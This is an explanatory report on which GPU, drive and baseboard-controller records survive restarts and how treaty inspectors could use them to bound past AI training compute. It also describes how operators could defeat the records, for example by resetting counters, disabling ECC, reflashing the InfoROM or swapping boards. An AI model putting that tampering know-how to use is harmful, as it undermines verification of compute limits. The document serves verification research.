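# What GPU, storage and baseboard controller records reveal about past computing use

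## What records does a server keep about itself, and what might an inspector ask of them?

Servers keep small records about their own condition. A graphics board stores a count of its memory errors, a drive keeps a running total of the data the server has written to it, and a management chip on the main board logs events such as overheating or a failed fan. Manufacturers built these records for maintenance and warranty work, but they might also help an inspector work out, months later, what the machines had been doing.

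An inspector would visit a data centre under an agreement that limits AI development, for instance by capping the size of training runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024) review how governments could check each other's compliance in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They rely heavily on physical inspection of data centres because many of the more technical methods still need years of development.

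Suppose the operator of a hall of 1,000 GPUs declares that it stood idle for 90 days, and an inspector arrives on day 91. The inspector has only the operator's word about 2.16 million GPU-hours of possible computing (1,000 GPUs × 2,160 hours). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats switched-off hardware as the fallback where inspectors cannot otherwise verify what chips are doing, but in that arrangement somebody checks continuously that the hardware stays off. Nobody watched this hall, so the inspector has to reconstruct its past use from whatever records the machines stored.

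### The devices, and why they keep records

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the processor that does most of the arithmetic in AI work. It sits on a board with its own fast memory. Bits in that memory occasionally flip accidentally, so the memory carries extra bits, called an error-correcting code or ECC. According to NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, the command-line tool administrators use to query its GPUs, the hardware repairs a single flipped bit but can only detect a double flip. The GPU counts both kinds of error. The InfoROM, a small non-volatile store on the board, holds error counts and configuration data.

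The drive holds software, training data and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model in training. It also keeps a standard set of health and usage figures known as SMART. In the NVM Express (2024) standard for a common type of fast server drive, these figures include the amount of data read and written, hours powered on, number of power cycles, minutes spent busy and an estimate of how much of the drive's life has been used.

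The baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small separate computer on the server board that monitors and controls the machine. It runs independently of the server's operating system and, as the NSA (2023) notes, stays available even when the server is shut down. It keeps the System Event Log (SEL), a dated list of hardware events. Intel, Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Dell's *Intelligent Platform Management Interface Specification* (2015), which defines how most software talks to a BMC, says the log is kept there so that a "post-mortem" record remains available if the main processors fail.

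All three devices run firmware, the software stored inside a device that makes it work, and the firmware usually writes the counters.

Manufacturers have practical reasons for keeping these records. Recent GPUs replace faulty rows of memory with spare ones, and under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, its rules for returned goods, the history of those replacements helps determine who gets a new board. A GPU qualifies if, for example, an uncorrectable error calls for another replacement in a memory bank that has already had eight, and NVIDIA's diagnostic tool confirms the failure. Operators use the same records. One of Meta's cluster health checks, documented in Facebook Research's *row_remap*, looks for GPUs with pending or failed replacements so that staff can reset or swap them. Drive makers also add their own figures to the standard ones. NVM Express' *Features for Error Reporting, SMART, Log Pages,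 Failures and management capabilities* mentions Intel's counts of failed flash operations, which help predict drive failures across a large fleet.

Manufacturers and inspectors both have reason to want records that a server's owner can't alter. The BMC specification includes an optional counter of power-on hours, usually used for warranty tracking. It defines a command to read the counter but none to clear or set it, since a resettable counter would be useless for checking warranty claims. But the designers had in mind a customer with a dubious claim, while Scher and Thiergart assume the inspector faces a well-resourced state.

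### What is left on day 91

A persistent record is a count or log kept in non-volatile memory, so it survives a loss of power. A volatile counter resets when the server loses power or when the driver (the software through which the operating system uses the GPU) reloads. Many of the figures in a server exist in both forms. For example, NVIDIA's tool shows volatile error counts next to aggregate counts, which persist indefinitely. On Linux, the driver unloads whenever no program is using the GPU, unless the administrator has configured it to stay loaded, so the volatile counts may reset with every job.

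Drives also keep some records through a restart and lose others. Under the NVM Express standard, a drive should clear its detailed error log at each power cycle but retain its SMART data, which include a lifetime count of error entries. After a restart, an inspector can therefore learn how many errors the drive has logged, but not what they were.

An operator can wipe every volatile counter in the hall with an ordinary restart on day 90, without needing to justify it, so an inspector who arrives late can rely only on persistent records. This is a considerable loss, because the figure an inspector would most like to have, how busy each GPU was, is volatile. NVIDIA's tool reports this figure over a sample period of between a sixth of a second and one second, so it can't show how busy a GPU was last week.

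### Switched on, worked hard, trained a model

The phrase "stood idle" is vague. An inspector might test whether the machines were switched on, whether they ran under heavy load, and whether they trained a model. Each takes more information to establish than the one before.

To show that a server was switched on, an inspector needs only a record of running time, such as the power-on hours in the drive or the BMC. A drive can show fewer hours than its server ran, because the NVM Express standard allows it to leave out time spent powered but in a non-operational state. A high figure doesn't prove that the server did any work, since it may have been idle while switched on.

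To show that the machines worked hard, an inspector needs a figure that grows with the amount of computing. A drive's busy time measures storage traffic, since the drive counts as busy while a read or write command is waiting for completion, and a GPU can compute for a long time on data already in memory. Live GPU utilization is not a much better measure. NVIDIA defines it as the share of time in which at least one program was executing on the chip, so a job that uses a small part of the GPU and a job that fills it can both show 100%. The manual also warns that readings can be high while the driver starts up, when the GPU is only scrubbing its own memory.

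Training is even harder to identify, because the same GPUs can also run finished models for customers or simulate the weather, and may be just as busy doing so. Scher and Thiergart consider whether inspectors could tell workloads apart using outside measurements such as power consumption. They think this would probably be difficult if a state were trying to disguise its work, but perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples. Those measurements are taken while the workload runs and contain far more information than a lifetime total. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 inspection scheme avoids the problem by having inspectors re-run parts of the declared training.

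A trustworthy record of no running time would settle all three claims at once, because a model cannot train on a machine that is off. A record of partial running time also helps, because it limits how much hidden work was possible. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and verifiers check it. The argument for compliance is that too few chip-hours are left unexplained for a violation. If the 1,000 GPUs had each run for only 50 hours in the 90 days, the hall could have done at most 50,000 GPU-hours of hidden work instead of 2.16 million. The inspector could calculate that limit without knowing what ran.

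### Four properties of a record

The usefulness of each record depends on how long it lasts, how much detail it gives about time and activity, which devices keep it, and who can alter it.

Records in non-volatile memory do not always last. Under the BMC specification, a full event log does not clear itself, because the earliest events best indicate the cause of a fault. Such a log might have filled up before the 90 days began and hold nothing from them. NVIDIA's *System Log* states that on BlueField, a network card with its own BMC, a full log drops its oldest entry to make room for the newest, so it might have held the relevant entries and since lost them. By contrast, NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* states that a replaced memory row stays replaced for the life of the GPU.

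Records with finer time resolution tend not to last as long. The utilization figure has a resolution of a second or better but disappears at once. The drive's total of data written lasts for the drive's life and increases in very fine steps of 512,000 bytes, but it has no dates, so it would look the same whether the writing took place last month or two years ago. The event log has dates, but it records hardware events and not ordinary computing.

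Servers differ in which records they keep. The BMC's power-on counter is optional. NVIDIA replaces memory rows only on GPUs of its Ampere generation (2020) and later. On older ones, NVIDIA's *Dynamic Page Retirement* explains, the driver stops using a whole page of memory after one double-bit error or two single-bit errors at the same address, and the InfoROM keeps the addresses. An inspector comparing old and new boards would therefore be comparing different kinds of record. A missing record can also be mistaken for evidence. In the NVM Express standard, a zero in the field for data written means that the drive does not report the figure, so an inspector who took the zero literally could mistake a used drive for an unused one.

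### Who can alter a record

An operator's means of altering a record fall into five levels of access, in order of how far each one reaches into the device.

An administrator with full control of the server's operating system can use commands to alter some of these records without modifying any device. They can reset a GPU's volatile error counts at any time. On generations before Ampere they can also reset the aggregate counts, but NVIDIA lists this as unsupported on Ampere and later. One standard command empties the BMC's event log, and another adds entries to it, so a log can contain events that never happened. A script could do all this on every server in the hall in minutes.

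Manufacturers also have service commands, the diagnostic and factory tools that technicians use on boards under repair. Public documentation of them is thin, but NVIDIA has described one case. On certain Hopper GPUs, the diagnostics run before a return can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by programming fuses in the hardware. The change also disrupted attestation, the signed statement of a device's identity and firmware, because older drivers did not recognise the altered hardware as legitimate. Service tools can therefore make lasting changes that no command in the nvidia-smi manual makes. This case does not show whether any of them can reset a usage counter.

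An operator who alters the firmware could make it stop the count, slow it, or give the inspector an invented figure. Neal Ziring of the NSA calls BMC firmware "highly privileged". How hard it is to replace depends largely on whether the device checks a signature before running it.

A technician can bypass the firmware by opening the server, connecting a programming tool to the memory chip that stores the counts, and rewriting the bytes. This requires knowledge of the data format and manual work on each board, which is a lot of labor in a hall of 1,000 GPUs.

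Last, the operator can replace the part with one whose history suits them better. This takes no understanding of the counters, and for a drive it may take a minute, so the levels are not ordered by difficulty. Serial numbers are the obvious defence, but they help only if someone recorded them beforehand. NVIDIA describes a GPU board's serial number as unique and immutable, and it matches the number printed on the board.

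### One reading or two

A single reading of a drive's power-on hours shows that the drive ran during a declared idle period only if the total is more than the drive could have accumulated before that period. Suppose an inspector reads the counter on day 91, just after a declared idle period of 90 days, and the drive went into service 600 days ago. The drive was in service for 510 days, or 12,240 hours, before the idle period began. If the counter shows 9,000 hours, the drive may have been off for all 90 days or on for all of them. If it shows 13,400 hours, the drive must have been on for at least 1,160 hours of the idle period.

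Now suppose that the inspector also read the drive on the day the idle period began.

| | First visit | Day 91 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-on hours | 6,900 | 9,000 | 2,100 |
| Data written (terabytes) | 310 | 400 | 90 |
| Minutes busy | 52,000 | 52,600 | 600 |

Subtracting the first visit's readings from the second's removes everything that happened before the first visit, including factory tests and use by any previous owner. The difference covers only the 90 days between visits. The drive had power for 2,100 of those 2,160 hours, which rules out any claim that the hall was switched off. If the operator says that the servers were on but had no work, the operator has to explain the 90 terabytes written to the drive. Writing 90 terabytes in 600 busy minutes means an average of 2.5 gigabytes a second, which looks much more like a few heavy bursts of writing than routine logging.

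Subtracting one reading from the other does not show when the use occurred within the interval. The ten busy hours might all have fallen on one day or been spread over three months, and only more frequent visits would narrow that down. Two readings can also reveal clumsy tampering, since a lifetime total should never fall. They are less useful against an operator who can write to the counter, unless it is a protected one that hardware allows only to rise. The operator also saw the first reading, and so knows to set the counter back to 6,900 hours or slightly more.

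## What does a GPU remember about its past use?

An inspector would probably start with the GPUs' records, because the GPUs would have done most of the computation if anyone trained a model in the hall. Nearly everything that NVIDIA documents as surviving a loss of power is stored in the InfoROM, which consists of several objects, each with its own version number. According to NVIDIA's manual, one object holds the board maker's configuration, another the ECC records and another the power-management data. A "black box" object (BBX) holds the GPU's running time.

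NVIDIA's *Data Persistence* explains how long each kind of information lasts. Some lasts only while the GPU is initialized, typically from when a program first tries to use it until the last program using it exits. Some lasts as long as the driver stays loaded in the operating system's kernel, which on most machines is until the next restart. Information in the InfoROM is stored on the board itself and lasts through restarts.

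NVIDIA also provides a function, documented in *cuda.core.system.InforomInfo*, that reads the InfoROM's contents from flash memory and verifies their checksums, which are short numbers calculated from the data. This catches accidental corruption. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has deliberately altered the records, because someone able to rewrite the contents can usually recalculate an ordinary checksum to match.

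### Memory error counts

When a GPU detects a memory error, it adds to both its volatile and its aggregate ECC counts. Reloading the driver or restarting the server resets the volatile count but not the aggregate count. Suppose a GPU has an aggregate count of 40 corrected errors on the inspector's first visit. Over the next 90 days it runs three jobs, and the driver reloads before each one. The GPU detects two errors during the first job, none during the second and five during the third, which leaves the volatile count at 5 and the aggregate count at 47. The operator then restarts the server, and the inspector finds a volatile count of 0 and an aggregate count that is still 47.

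The seven extra errors show that the GPU was on at some point between the visits, with ECC enabled, but not when or for how long. They don't quite show that a program was running, since the GPU scrubs its memory while the driver starts up and might conceivably find an error then. If the count hasn't changed, the inspector learns very little, because memory errors are irregular.

GPUs from the Ampere generation on break down their lifetime count of uncorrectable errors in SRAM, the small fast memory inside the chip, by where the errors occurred. The categories include the L2 cache, the arithmetic units and the microcontrollers. An error in an arithmetic unit seems a slightly better sign of computing than one in a microcontroller, because microcontrollers run whenever the GPU is on.

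An inspector comparing two readings should take both with the same driver version and the same tool. NVIDIA's *Change Log* for NVML, the management library on which nvidia-smi is built, records a fix in version 565 for error counts that differed between nvidia-smi and the library. Version 575 changed one of the counting functions to "better account for transient vs. permanent errors". A count could therefore differ between visits simply because the operator updated the driver.

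The operator can also keep the error count from rising by switching ECC off with one nvidia-smi command, which requires administrator access and takes effect at the next reboot. The setting persists until someone changes it. With ECC off, the GPU cannot detect flipped bits, so a hidden job should add nothing to the error counts. Errors also go uncorrected, which an operator might accept for some jobs and not for others. Some machines run with ECC off anyway. *GPUThor* (2026), which studies how an attacker can deliberately flip bits in GPU memory, reports that the researchers' cloud provider did not give them permission to enable ECC on the cards they rented.

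The board has a configuration checksum that covers the ECC and power settings, and NVIDIA notes that it changes when a user enables or disables ECC. But the checksum reflects only the configuration at the moment of reading. If the operator switches ECC off for the job and back on before the inspector returns, the checksum should match the one from the first visit and so not reveal the change.

### Retired pages and remapped rows

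When part of a GPU's memory starts to fail, the GPU or its driver takes it out of use and records this in the InfoROM. These entries are harder to remove than an error count, because the machine needs them to avoid using the bad memory again.

Before Ampere, the driver did this in software by retiring whole pages of memory. According to NVIDIA's 2013 guide, a retirement takes effect only after the driver reloads. When it loads, the driver reads the stored addresses and prevents programs from using those pages. A board can retire at most 64 pages, and a retired page never returns to service.

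NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the reference for the library's functions, describes a function that returns each retired page's address and a timestamp. Few InfoROM records have dates, since most are totals. If the operator claims that a GPU was switched off for all 90 days, but the inspector finds a retired page with a timestamp from day 40, the GPU must have been on that day unless the timestamp is wrong. It could be wrong if the driver takes the time from the server's clock, which an administrator can set to any date.

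The retired-page entries can also be used to check the error counts. On these older boards an administrator can reset the aggregate counts, but the nvidia-smi manual lists no command for clearing retired pages. After a reset, a board could therefore report no double-bit errors in its lifetime but still list a page retired because of one. An inspector could ask the operator about the mismatch, which may have an innocent explanation, such as a refurbisher resetting the counts before selling the board.

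From Ampere on, the hardware replaces a memory row with a spare after one uncorrectable error or several correctable ones in that row. NVIDIA gives a maximum of 512 such replacements, called remappings, for the GPU's main memory. Each bank, a subdivision of the memory, has its own spare rows. NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* gives an example of a GPU with 640 banks and eight spare rows in each, or 5,120 in all. That GPU could reach the 512 limit with 90% of its spare rows unused, and a single bad bank could run out after only eight remappings.

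The GPU starts using the spare row only after a reset. An operator can't avoid the record by delaying the reset, though, because the reported figure is the number of entries in the InfoROM, which includes rows not yet replaced in hardware. A separate flag shows whether any replacement is pending. If the flag is set, the error probably happened after the last reset.

nvidia-smi also shows how many spare rows are left, by sorting the banks into groups. In another of NVIDIA's examples, 635 banks have all eight spares, three have seven and two have only one. That GPU has used 17 spare rows: one in each of the three banks, and seven in each of the two. An inspector could compare this with the reported count of rows remapped for uncorrectable errors. The comparison leaves out rows remapped for correctable errors, because those don't reduce the reported availability. It is also less exact for banks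 with two to six spares, which all go into one group.

If a bank has no spare rows left, the GPU can take a spare row it had been using to replace a row with correctable errors and use it for a row with a new uncorrectable error. In version 580, NVIDIA added a separate count of "inactive" remapped rows, which may track these cases. An inspector who sees fewer active remappings on a second visit should check the inactive count before suspecting tampering.

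The newer system seems less useful than the older one for dating past use. The library function for remapped rows returns their number, whether a remapping is pending and whether any has failed, but no timestamps. The driver reports each new remapping to the operating system's log as Xid 63 and each failed attempt as Xid 64. That log would normally give a date, but it is on the server's own disk, where the operator can delete it.

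The newer records do have one advantage, which is that NVIDIA makes the remapping figures and ECC statistics available "out of band", through a management connection that doesn't depend on the host's operating system. An inspector could compare these readings with those from the host, and the two might disagree if the operator had altered the host's software to display false figures.

InfoROM entries can also go missing without tampering. The 2013 guide describes a timing problem in which the driver may fail to record a page before the job ends, most commonly when a machine shuts down after a double-bit error. NVIDIA's remedy was to turn off persistence mode, the setting that keeps the driver loaded between jobs, because this forces out pending writes. A sudden power loss before a write finishes could presumably also prevent an entry from being saved.

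### Time Run

The most useful figure in the InfoROM for an inspector is probably Time Run. NVIDIA's *nvmlBBXTimeData_v1_t Struct Reference* (2026) defines it as the "cumulative number of seconds the GPU has had the driver loaded". It is part of the black box object and, unlike the error counts, increases even when no errors occur.

It became readable to outsiders only recently, when NVIDIA added the library function between versions 590 and 595. NVIDIA's *Version 595.58.03(Linux)/595.97(Windows)* (2026), the release notes for its data centre driver, dates the release to March 24, 2026, and UbuntuHandbook's *NVIDIA 595.58.03 Released with Better Wayland & Linux Gaming Support* (2026) describes that version as the first stable Linux release of the 595 series. The function covers "all products with an inforom", but it can return an error if a particular device doesn't support it.

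NVIDIA doesn't say how far back the total goes. The black box is older than the new function, since a way to check when it was last saved first appears in NVIDIA's change log under version 535. If boards were already accumulating running time then, a GPU bought in 2022 may hold its whole history. If the count began with driver 595, the same GPU would show only the time since its operator installed that driver. An owner could find out by installing the new driver on a well-used board and reading the total immediately. A total of several years would mean the board had been counting all along.

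A GPU whose driver stays loaded for 90 days adds 7,776,000 seconds (90 × 24 × 60 × 60) to Time Run, whether it trains a model or does nothing throughout. That increase contradicts a declaration that the hall was powered off for those 90 days. If the operator declared only that the hall was idle, the increase is consistent with both an honest declaration and a three-month training run.

A small increase is more informative. In the example from the previous section, the drive had power for 2,100 of the 2,160 hours between visits. Suppose Time Run on that server's GPUs went up by only 180,000 seconds, or 50 hours. Each GPU could then have done at most 50 hours of work with the driver loaded, even though the server was on for most of the three months. If all 1,000 GPUs show the same increase, the limit for the whole hall is 50,000 GPU-hours. This assumes that the figures are genuine and that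 the boards are the same ones as before. The inspector can check the boards against a list of serial numbers.

#### What counts as loaded?

NVIDIA's documents use "driver loaded" in two slightly different ways. The nvidia-smi manual says that on Linux the driver unloads when no program is using the GPU. *Data Persistence* says that when the last program exits, the GPU shuts down its working state, but the driver often remains in the kernel until the server restarts. The definition of Time Run fits either meaning.

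A hall that was on but supposedly idle could show very different Time Run values, depending on when the counter increases. If it increases whenever the driver is in the kernel, an idle server adds 24 hours a day. If it increases only while the GPU is initialized, an idle server might add almost nothing, and an increase of 7,776,000 seconds would mean that something had kept the GPU open for 90 days. That still wouldn't prove that the GPU did any work. Persistence mode keeps the GPU initialized, and nvidia-smi counts as a program using it, so ordinary health monitoring could have the same effect.

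An inspector could settle the point on a spare server by turning persistence mode off, reading Time Run, leaving the GPU untouched for an hour with the server on, and reading it again. The inspector would be wise to repeat the test for each driver version in the hall.

#### Who writes it, and how often?

NVIDIA hasn't publicly explained whether the driver on the host or firmware on the GPU writes Time Run. According to the 2013 guide to page retirement, the driver decides which pages to retire, but a good deal of work has since moved onto the GPU. Torvalds (2023), *Merge tag 'topic/nvidia-gsp-2023-11-03'*, which added support for NVIDIA's newer firmware to Linux, includes a description of the change by the developer Dave Airlie. He writes that on Turing and later generations, this firmware runs on a small processor inside the GPU and takes over nearly all of the GPU's start-up and power management.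 The job of writing Time Run may or may not have moved there too. The answer affects how much work it would take to run a GPU without adding to its total, because an administrator can replace a host driver fairly easily.

NVIDIA's software gathers the black box data and writes them to the InfoROM in batches, called flushes. NVML can report when the latest flush began and how many microseconds it took. In NVIDIA's open driver code, the same request returns "not ready" if no flush has yet taken place. NVIDIA doesn't publish the interval between flushes, but anyone with a running GPU could measure it by reading the latest flush time every few seconds.

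The interval between saves determines how much running time a power cut could erase. If the software saves once an hour, an operator who cuts the power instead of shutting down properly hides at most an hour. That is about 0.2% of a three-week (504-hour) training run. If it saves once a day, the loss could reach almost 5%. Power cuts could hide much more if the work were split into short jobs that each ended before the next save, though repeatedly cutting power to a thousand GPUs would be a cumbersome way to train a model.

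This function returns only the latest flush "during the current run", so after a restart an inspector can't use it to find out when the previous run ended. If the InfoROM also keeps the time of the last flush from an earlier run, and NVIDIA made it readable, it would show approximately when the GPU was last used. For a hall that was supposed to have been off since day 1, that date would be more useful than any of the totals.

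The "black box" may hold more than running time, since its name suggests a flight recorder. NVIDIA's public functions return only Time Run and the details of the latest flush, so an inspectorate would have to get any other data from NVIDIA.

### Information that does not persist

The best evidence of heavy use is elsewhere on the GPU, in records that don't last. Utilization readings cover only the past second or less. Energy use is more promising because the GPU keeps a running total in millijoules, but NVIDIA's library reports only the total since the driver was last reloaded.

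This matters because energy use would distinguish an idle GPU from a busy one. Suppose a GPU draws 60 watts when idle and averages 600 watts in training. Over 90 days it would use about 130 kilowatt-hours idle or about 1,300 in training, but Time Run would be the same in both cases.

An agreement could get around the problem by requiring the operator to keep the driver loaded between two visits whenever a hall is declared to be on but idle. The energy total would then cover the whole interval. If the operator broke the rule and reloaded the driver on day 89, the total would restart from zero and might be only 1.4 kilowatt-hours on day 90. Time Run would show that the driver had been loaded for three months, and a GPU would use far more energy than that over three months, even when idle. The inspector would know that the operator had lost the evidence, though not what the GPU had been doing.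 Crashes and updates also reload the driver, so the agreement would need a way to report them.

An inspector would learn even more from process accounting. When an administrator turns it on, the driver keeps statistics for every computing program that uses the GPU, including how long it ran. NVML 610 added the number of utilization samples and their sum, so an inspector should be able to calculate how busy each program kept the GPU on average. The statistics remain available after a program ends, until the driver unloads from the kernel, so they could cover all 90 days on a server that nobody restarts.

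Accounting is a good tool for an operator who wants to demonstrate compliance, but one who doesn't can easily defeat it. The list of records has a fixed size, and new programs overwrite the oldest entries. The setting that turns accounting on lasts only while the GPU is initialized, so to keep it on, the operator would also have to use persistence mode or keep some program running. An administrator can turn accounting off or clear the list with a single command.

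The GPU's event records have the same weakness. nvidia-smi can display a log of events and a set of error reports in a standard industry format, but only those since the driver loaded. The manual also describes counters for how long various limits have slowed the chip down. One measures the time the chip ran below its requested speed because it was drawing too much power, which should rise during heavy work. Other counters measure the data that GPUs exchange over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between them. These would be of interest because training across several GPUs involves a lot of such traffic. The manual doesn't give a lifetime for either kind of counter, so an inspector shouldn't expect them to outlast a restart.

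One wear figure may be an exception. Some NVIDIA GPUs have a feature called power smoothing, which reduces swings in electricity use in large data centres. NVIDIA says the circuitry wears down with use, and nvidia-smi reports the percentage of its life remaining. This figure presumably persists across restarts, since it would make little sense if it returned to 100% each time, but NVIDIA doesn't say where it is stored.

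If the percentage does persist, a drop from 96% to 93% between visits would be evidence that the GPU had done more than sit in a rack with its driver loaded. How much more is unclear, because NVIDIA hasn't published how many hours of use correspond to one percentage point. An administrator can also prevent the wear by switching power smoothing off, so a steady percentage wouldn't support a claim that the hall was unused.

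### What an administrator can clear

An administrator can wipe the volatile records, but can reset the aggregate ECC counts only on boards older than Ampere. An administrator can also reset the NVLink error counters on earlier versions of the link, but not on the fifth. The nvidia-smi manual contains no command for resetting Time Run or removing a remapped row.

A record isn't necessarily permanent just because this tool has no command to reset it. *GPUThor* reports using NVIDIA's flashing tool, nvflash, to rewrite the InfoROM of an Ampere GPU so that the GPU would not replace rows damaged in the experiments. This requires a different kind of access from running a reset command, but it shows that "not supported" in the manual means only that the command is unavailable, not that the memory chip can't be rewritten.

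The operator also has less noticeable options that don't involve clearing any records. Switching ECC off keeps new errors out of the counts, and unloading the driver whenever the GPUs have no work keeps Time Run low. Unloading the driver is legitimate, and an honest operator might do it to make Time Run more useful.

### Other manufacturers

AMD's data centre GPUs also keep a list of bad memory pages in an EEPROM, a small non-volatile memory chip. According to the change log for AMD's management library, ROCm 7.0.2 added a field that compares the number of retired pages with a set threshold, which is 128 pages in AMD's example. As with NVIDIA's retired pages, an entry shows that the memory developed a fault while the GPU was on, but the list doesn't show how long the GPU ran.

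The AMD list is easier to erase. An administrator can empty it by writing to ras_eeprom_reset, a debugging file that AMD's Linux driver has included for developers who inject errors on purpose and want to clear the records afterwards. An empty list on an AMD GPU might therefore mean healthy memory or a recent reset, and an inspector would need an earlier reading to tell which.

Less is public about other accelerators. Google runs most of its TPUs in its own data centres and rents them out as a cloud service, so few outsiders handle the boards. Huawei's management tool for its Ascend chips reports memory errors. Neither company appears to document a lifetime total comparable to Time Run. An agreement covering these chips would probably have to require the manufacturers to disclose what the boards store, since an inspector can't interpret a missing record without knowing whether the board was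 designed to keep one.

Every row in the table below except the last covers NVIDIA GPUs. The final column covers only an administrator's ordinary commands, not altered firmware or direct changes to the InfoROM.

| Record | How long it lasts | What it shows | Can an administrator clear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile ECC counts | Until the driver reloads or the GPU shuts down its working state | Memory errors since then | Yes |
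| Aggregate ECC counts | Life of the board | Memory errors detected while ECC was on | Yes before Ampere; no since |
| Retired pages (before Ampere) | Life of the board; up to 64 pages | Failed memory, with a timestamp | No documented command |
| Remapped rows (Ampere and later) | Life of the GPU; up to 512 rows | Failed memory, without a date | No documented command |
| Time Run | Kept in the InfoROM through restarts | Seconds with the driver loaded, whether busy or idle | No documented command |
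| Power-smoothing wear | Presumably the life of the circuitry | Use of the power-smoothing feature | No documented command, but can switch the feature off |
| Energy total | Until the driver reloads | Electricity used since then | Yes, by reloading the driver |
| Process accounting | Until the driver unloads or newer entries overwrite it | Which programs ran, and for how long | Yes |
| Event records | Until the driver reloads | Faults and other events since then | Yes, by reloading the driver |
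| Utilization | One second or less | How much of that time the GPU was executing a program | Disappears by itself |
| AMD's bad-page list | Kept on the board through restarts | Failed memory | Yes, through a debugging file in the Linux driver |

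## How much use do GPU memory errors reveal?

The error counts and remapped rows on a GPU board can last for years. They record faults rather than work, but they would give a rough measure of use if errors occurred at a steady rate per hour of computing. An inspector who knew that rate could divide the increase in the error count by it to estimate how many hours the GPUs had worked. Published error records from several large computers make it possible to test whether the rate is steady.

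### Why bits flip, and when the GPU notices

A memory cell stores a bit as a small electric charge. Natural radiation can disturb the charge, or the charge can leak into a neighbouring cell, especially at extreme temperatures or when a program accesses the memory intensively. These errors last only until a program writes to the cell again. Other errors persist because the cell has a manufacturing defect or has worn out. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) discusses most of these causes but leaves open which of them produced the double-bit errors it studied.

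Whatever the cause, the GPU detects a flipped bit only when something reads that part of the memory, because that is when it checks the ECC bits. If a program overwrites the location first, the error is never counted. An idle GPU reads little of its memory, so it may log few errors even if its bits flip as often as those of a busy one. Oles and colleagues compared power use before errors with power use at other times. The difference in peak power was slightly clearer over the previous 15 minutes than over the last minute, so they infer that minutes or even tens of minutes can pass between an error and its detection.

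Newer memory also corrects some errors itself, and the GPU's counts presumably leave these out. The H100, NVIDIA's data centre GPU of the Hopper generation, uses a stacked memory called HBM3. According to *RangeGuard* (2026), HBM3 chips have built-in error correction that repairs many errors before they leave the chip.

### Error rates on Delta

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful recent figures. They come from Delta, a computer at the University of Illinois that researchers across the United States use for both AI and scientific work. Delta has 448 Ampere-generation A100 GPUs and 608 H100s. The A100 records run from October 2022 to March 2025, and the H100 records cover the last 146 days of that period.

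| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Memory per GPU | 40 GB | 96 GB |
| GPU-hours observed | 9.6 million | 2.1 million |
| Average utilization | 51% | 41% |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 24 |
| Successful row remappings | 34 | 16 |
| Failed row remappings | 0 | 8 |
| Average hours between errors, per GPU | 283,271 | 88,768 |
| Errors per GPU per year | 0.03 | 0.10 |

"Uncorrectable" errors here also include repeated single-bit errors at the same location. These account for 33 of the 34 errors on the A100s, while 17 of the 24 on the H100s were double-bit errors. The researchers inferred the number of uncorrectable errors by adding successful and failed remappings, so the agreement between those rows of the table is not independent confirmation.

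At these rates, an average H100 would go about ten years between errors, and an average A100 more than thirty. Most of the difference comes from the H100's larger memory. Per gigabyte, the H100's time between errors was only about a quarter shorter than the A100's. Cui and colleagues suggest that a lower signalling voltage and the difficulty of cooling more memory stacks may explain the rest.

They attribute the eight failed remappings to a lack of spare rows. An inspector who counted only successful remappings would have missed a third of the H100s' errors.

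Both rates are based on very few errors. Even if the 24 H100 errors were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.15 per GPU per year. The rate may also change as the machines age. While Delta's staff were still testing the system and replacing parts, critical GPU errors of all kinds were about ten times as frequent as later. A board's lifetime count may therefore include many errors from before it did any useful work, which is one more reason for an inspector to take two readings.

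### Error rates in large training runs

An uncorrectable error usually ends the job. In November 2024 a double-bit error on one of Delta's H100s stopped a job that had been running for almost 23 hours, and the server was then out of service for 19 hours. Companies that train large models therefore count such interruptions, and their reports provide a second estimate of the error rate.

*RangeGuard* cites Meta's figures for training Llama 3, a large language model, on 16,384 H100s. Uncorrectable memory errors interrupted training 72 times in 54 days, or about 0.03 times per GPU per year, which is less than a third of the rate for Delta's H100s. Yet Meta's GPUs were presumably busy nearly all the time, while Delta's averaged 41% utilization. If errors depended mainly on use, Meta's rate should have been higher. The comparison isn't exact, since an interruption isn't quite the same as an error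 and Delta's H100s share a module with the server's main processor. Still, it suggests that other differences between fleets can easily affect error rates more than differences in use do.

Newer reports give the share of failures due to memory. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), HBM3 memory caused 155 interruptions on 32,000 GPUs, or 22.9% of the total, more than any other cause. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) attributes two of 17 failures (11.8%) on a cluster of 504 GPUs to ECC errors, compared with 38.9% in Minder, an earlier set of figures from large-scale training. With so few failures, two more ECC errors would have almost doubled the 11.8% share.

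The way operators choose machines for training could also mislead an inspector. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so they were excluded before large training runs. In a data center that does this, the GPUs with the most errors might have done the least training.

### Do busy GPUs log more errors?

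*Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares error counts with utilization, power and temperature on the Delta, Polaris and Perlmutter supercomputers. Its records cover 10,693 GPUs and 67.77 million GPU-hours. These records are especially relevant to an inspector because the researchers detected errors from increases in the GPUs' aggregate counts.

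The researchers found that GPU memory errors were only weakly correlated with utilization, power and temperature. The correlation with utilization was 0.20 on Delta and 0.18 on Polaris, and Perlmutter's logs didn't include utilization. If these are ordinary linear correlations, differences in utilization account for about 4% of the variation in errors. Correlations with power ranged from 0.14 to 0.32, and those with temperature from 0.01 to 0.19. The researchers had no access to job records, so they couldn't compare applications.

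Oles and colleagues did have job records, as well as per-second power and temperature readings, from the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Summit had 27,756 V100s, the data centre GPU before the A100. The researchers compared what each GPU had been doing before a double-bit error with 50,000 randomly chosen moments. They excluded any error that came within five days of another on the same GPU, since both might have had the same cause. That left 166 errors. In 72 of these cases, the GPU's power draw had never passed 80 watts during the current job, so the job had apparently not used the GPU at all.

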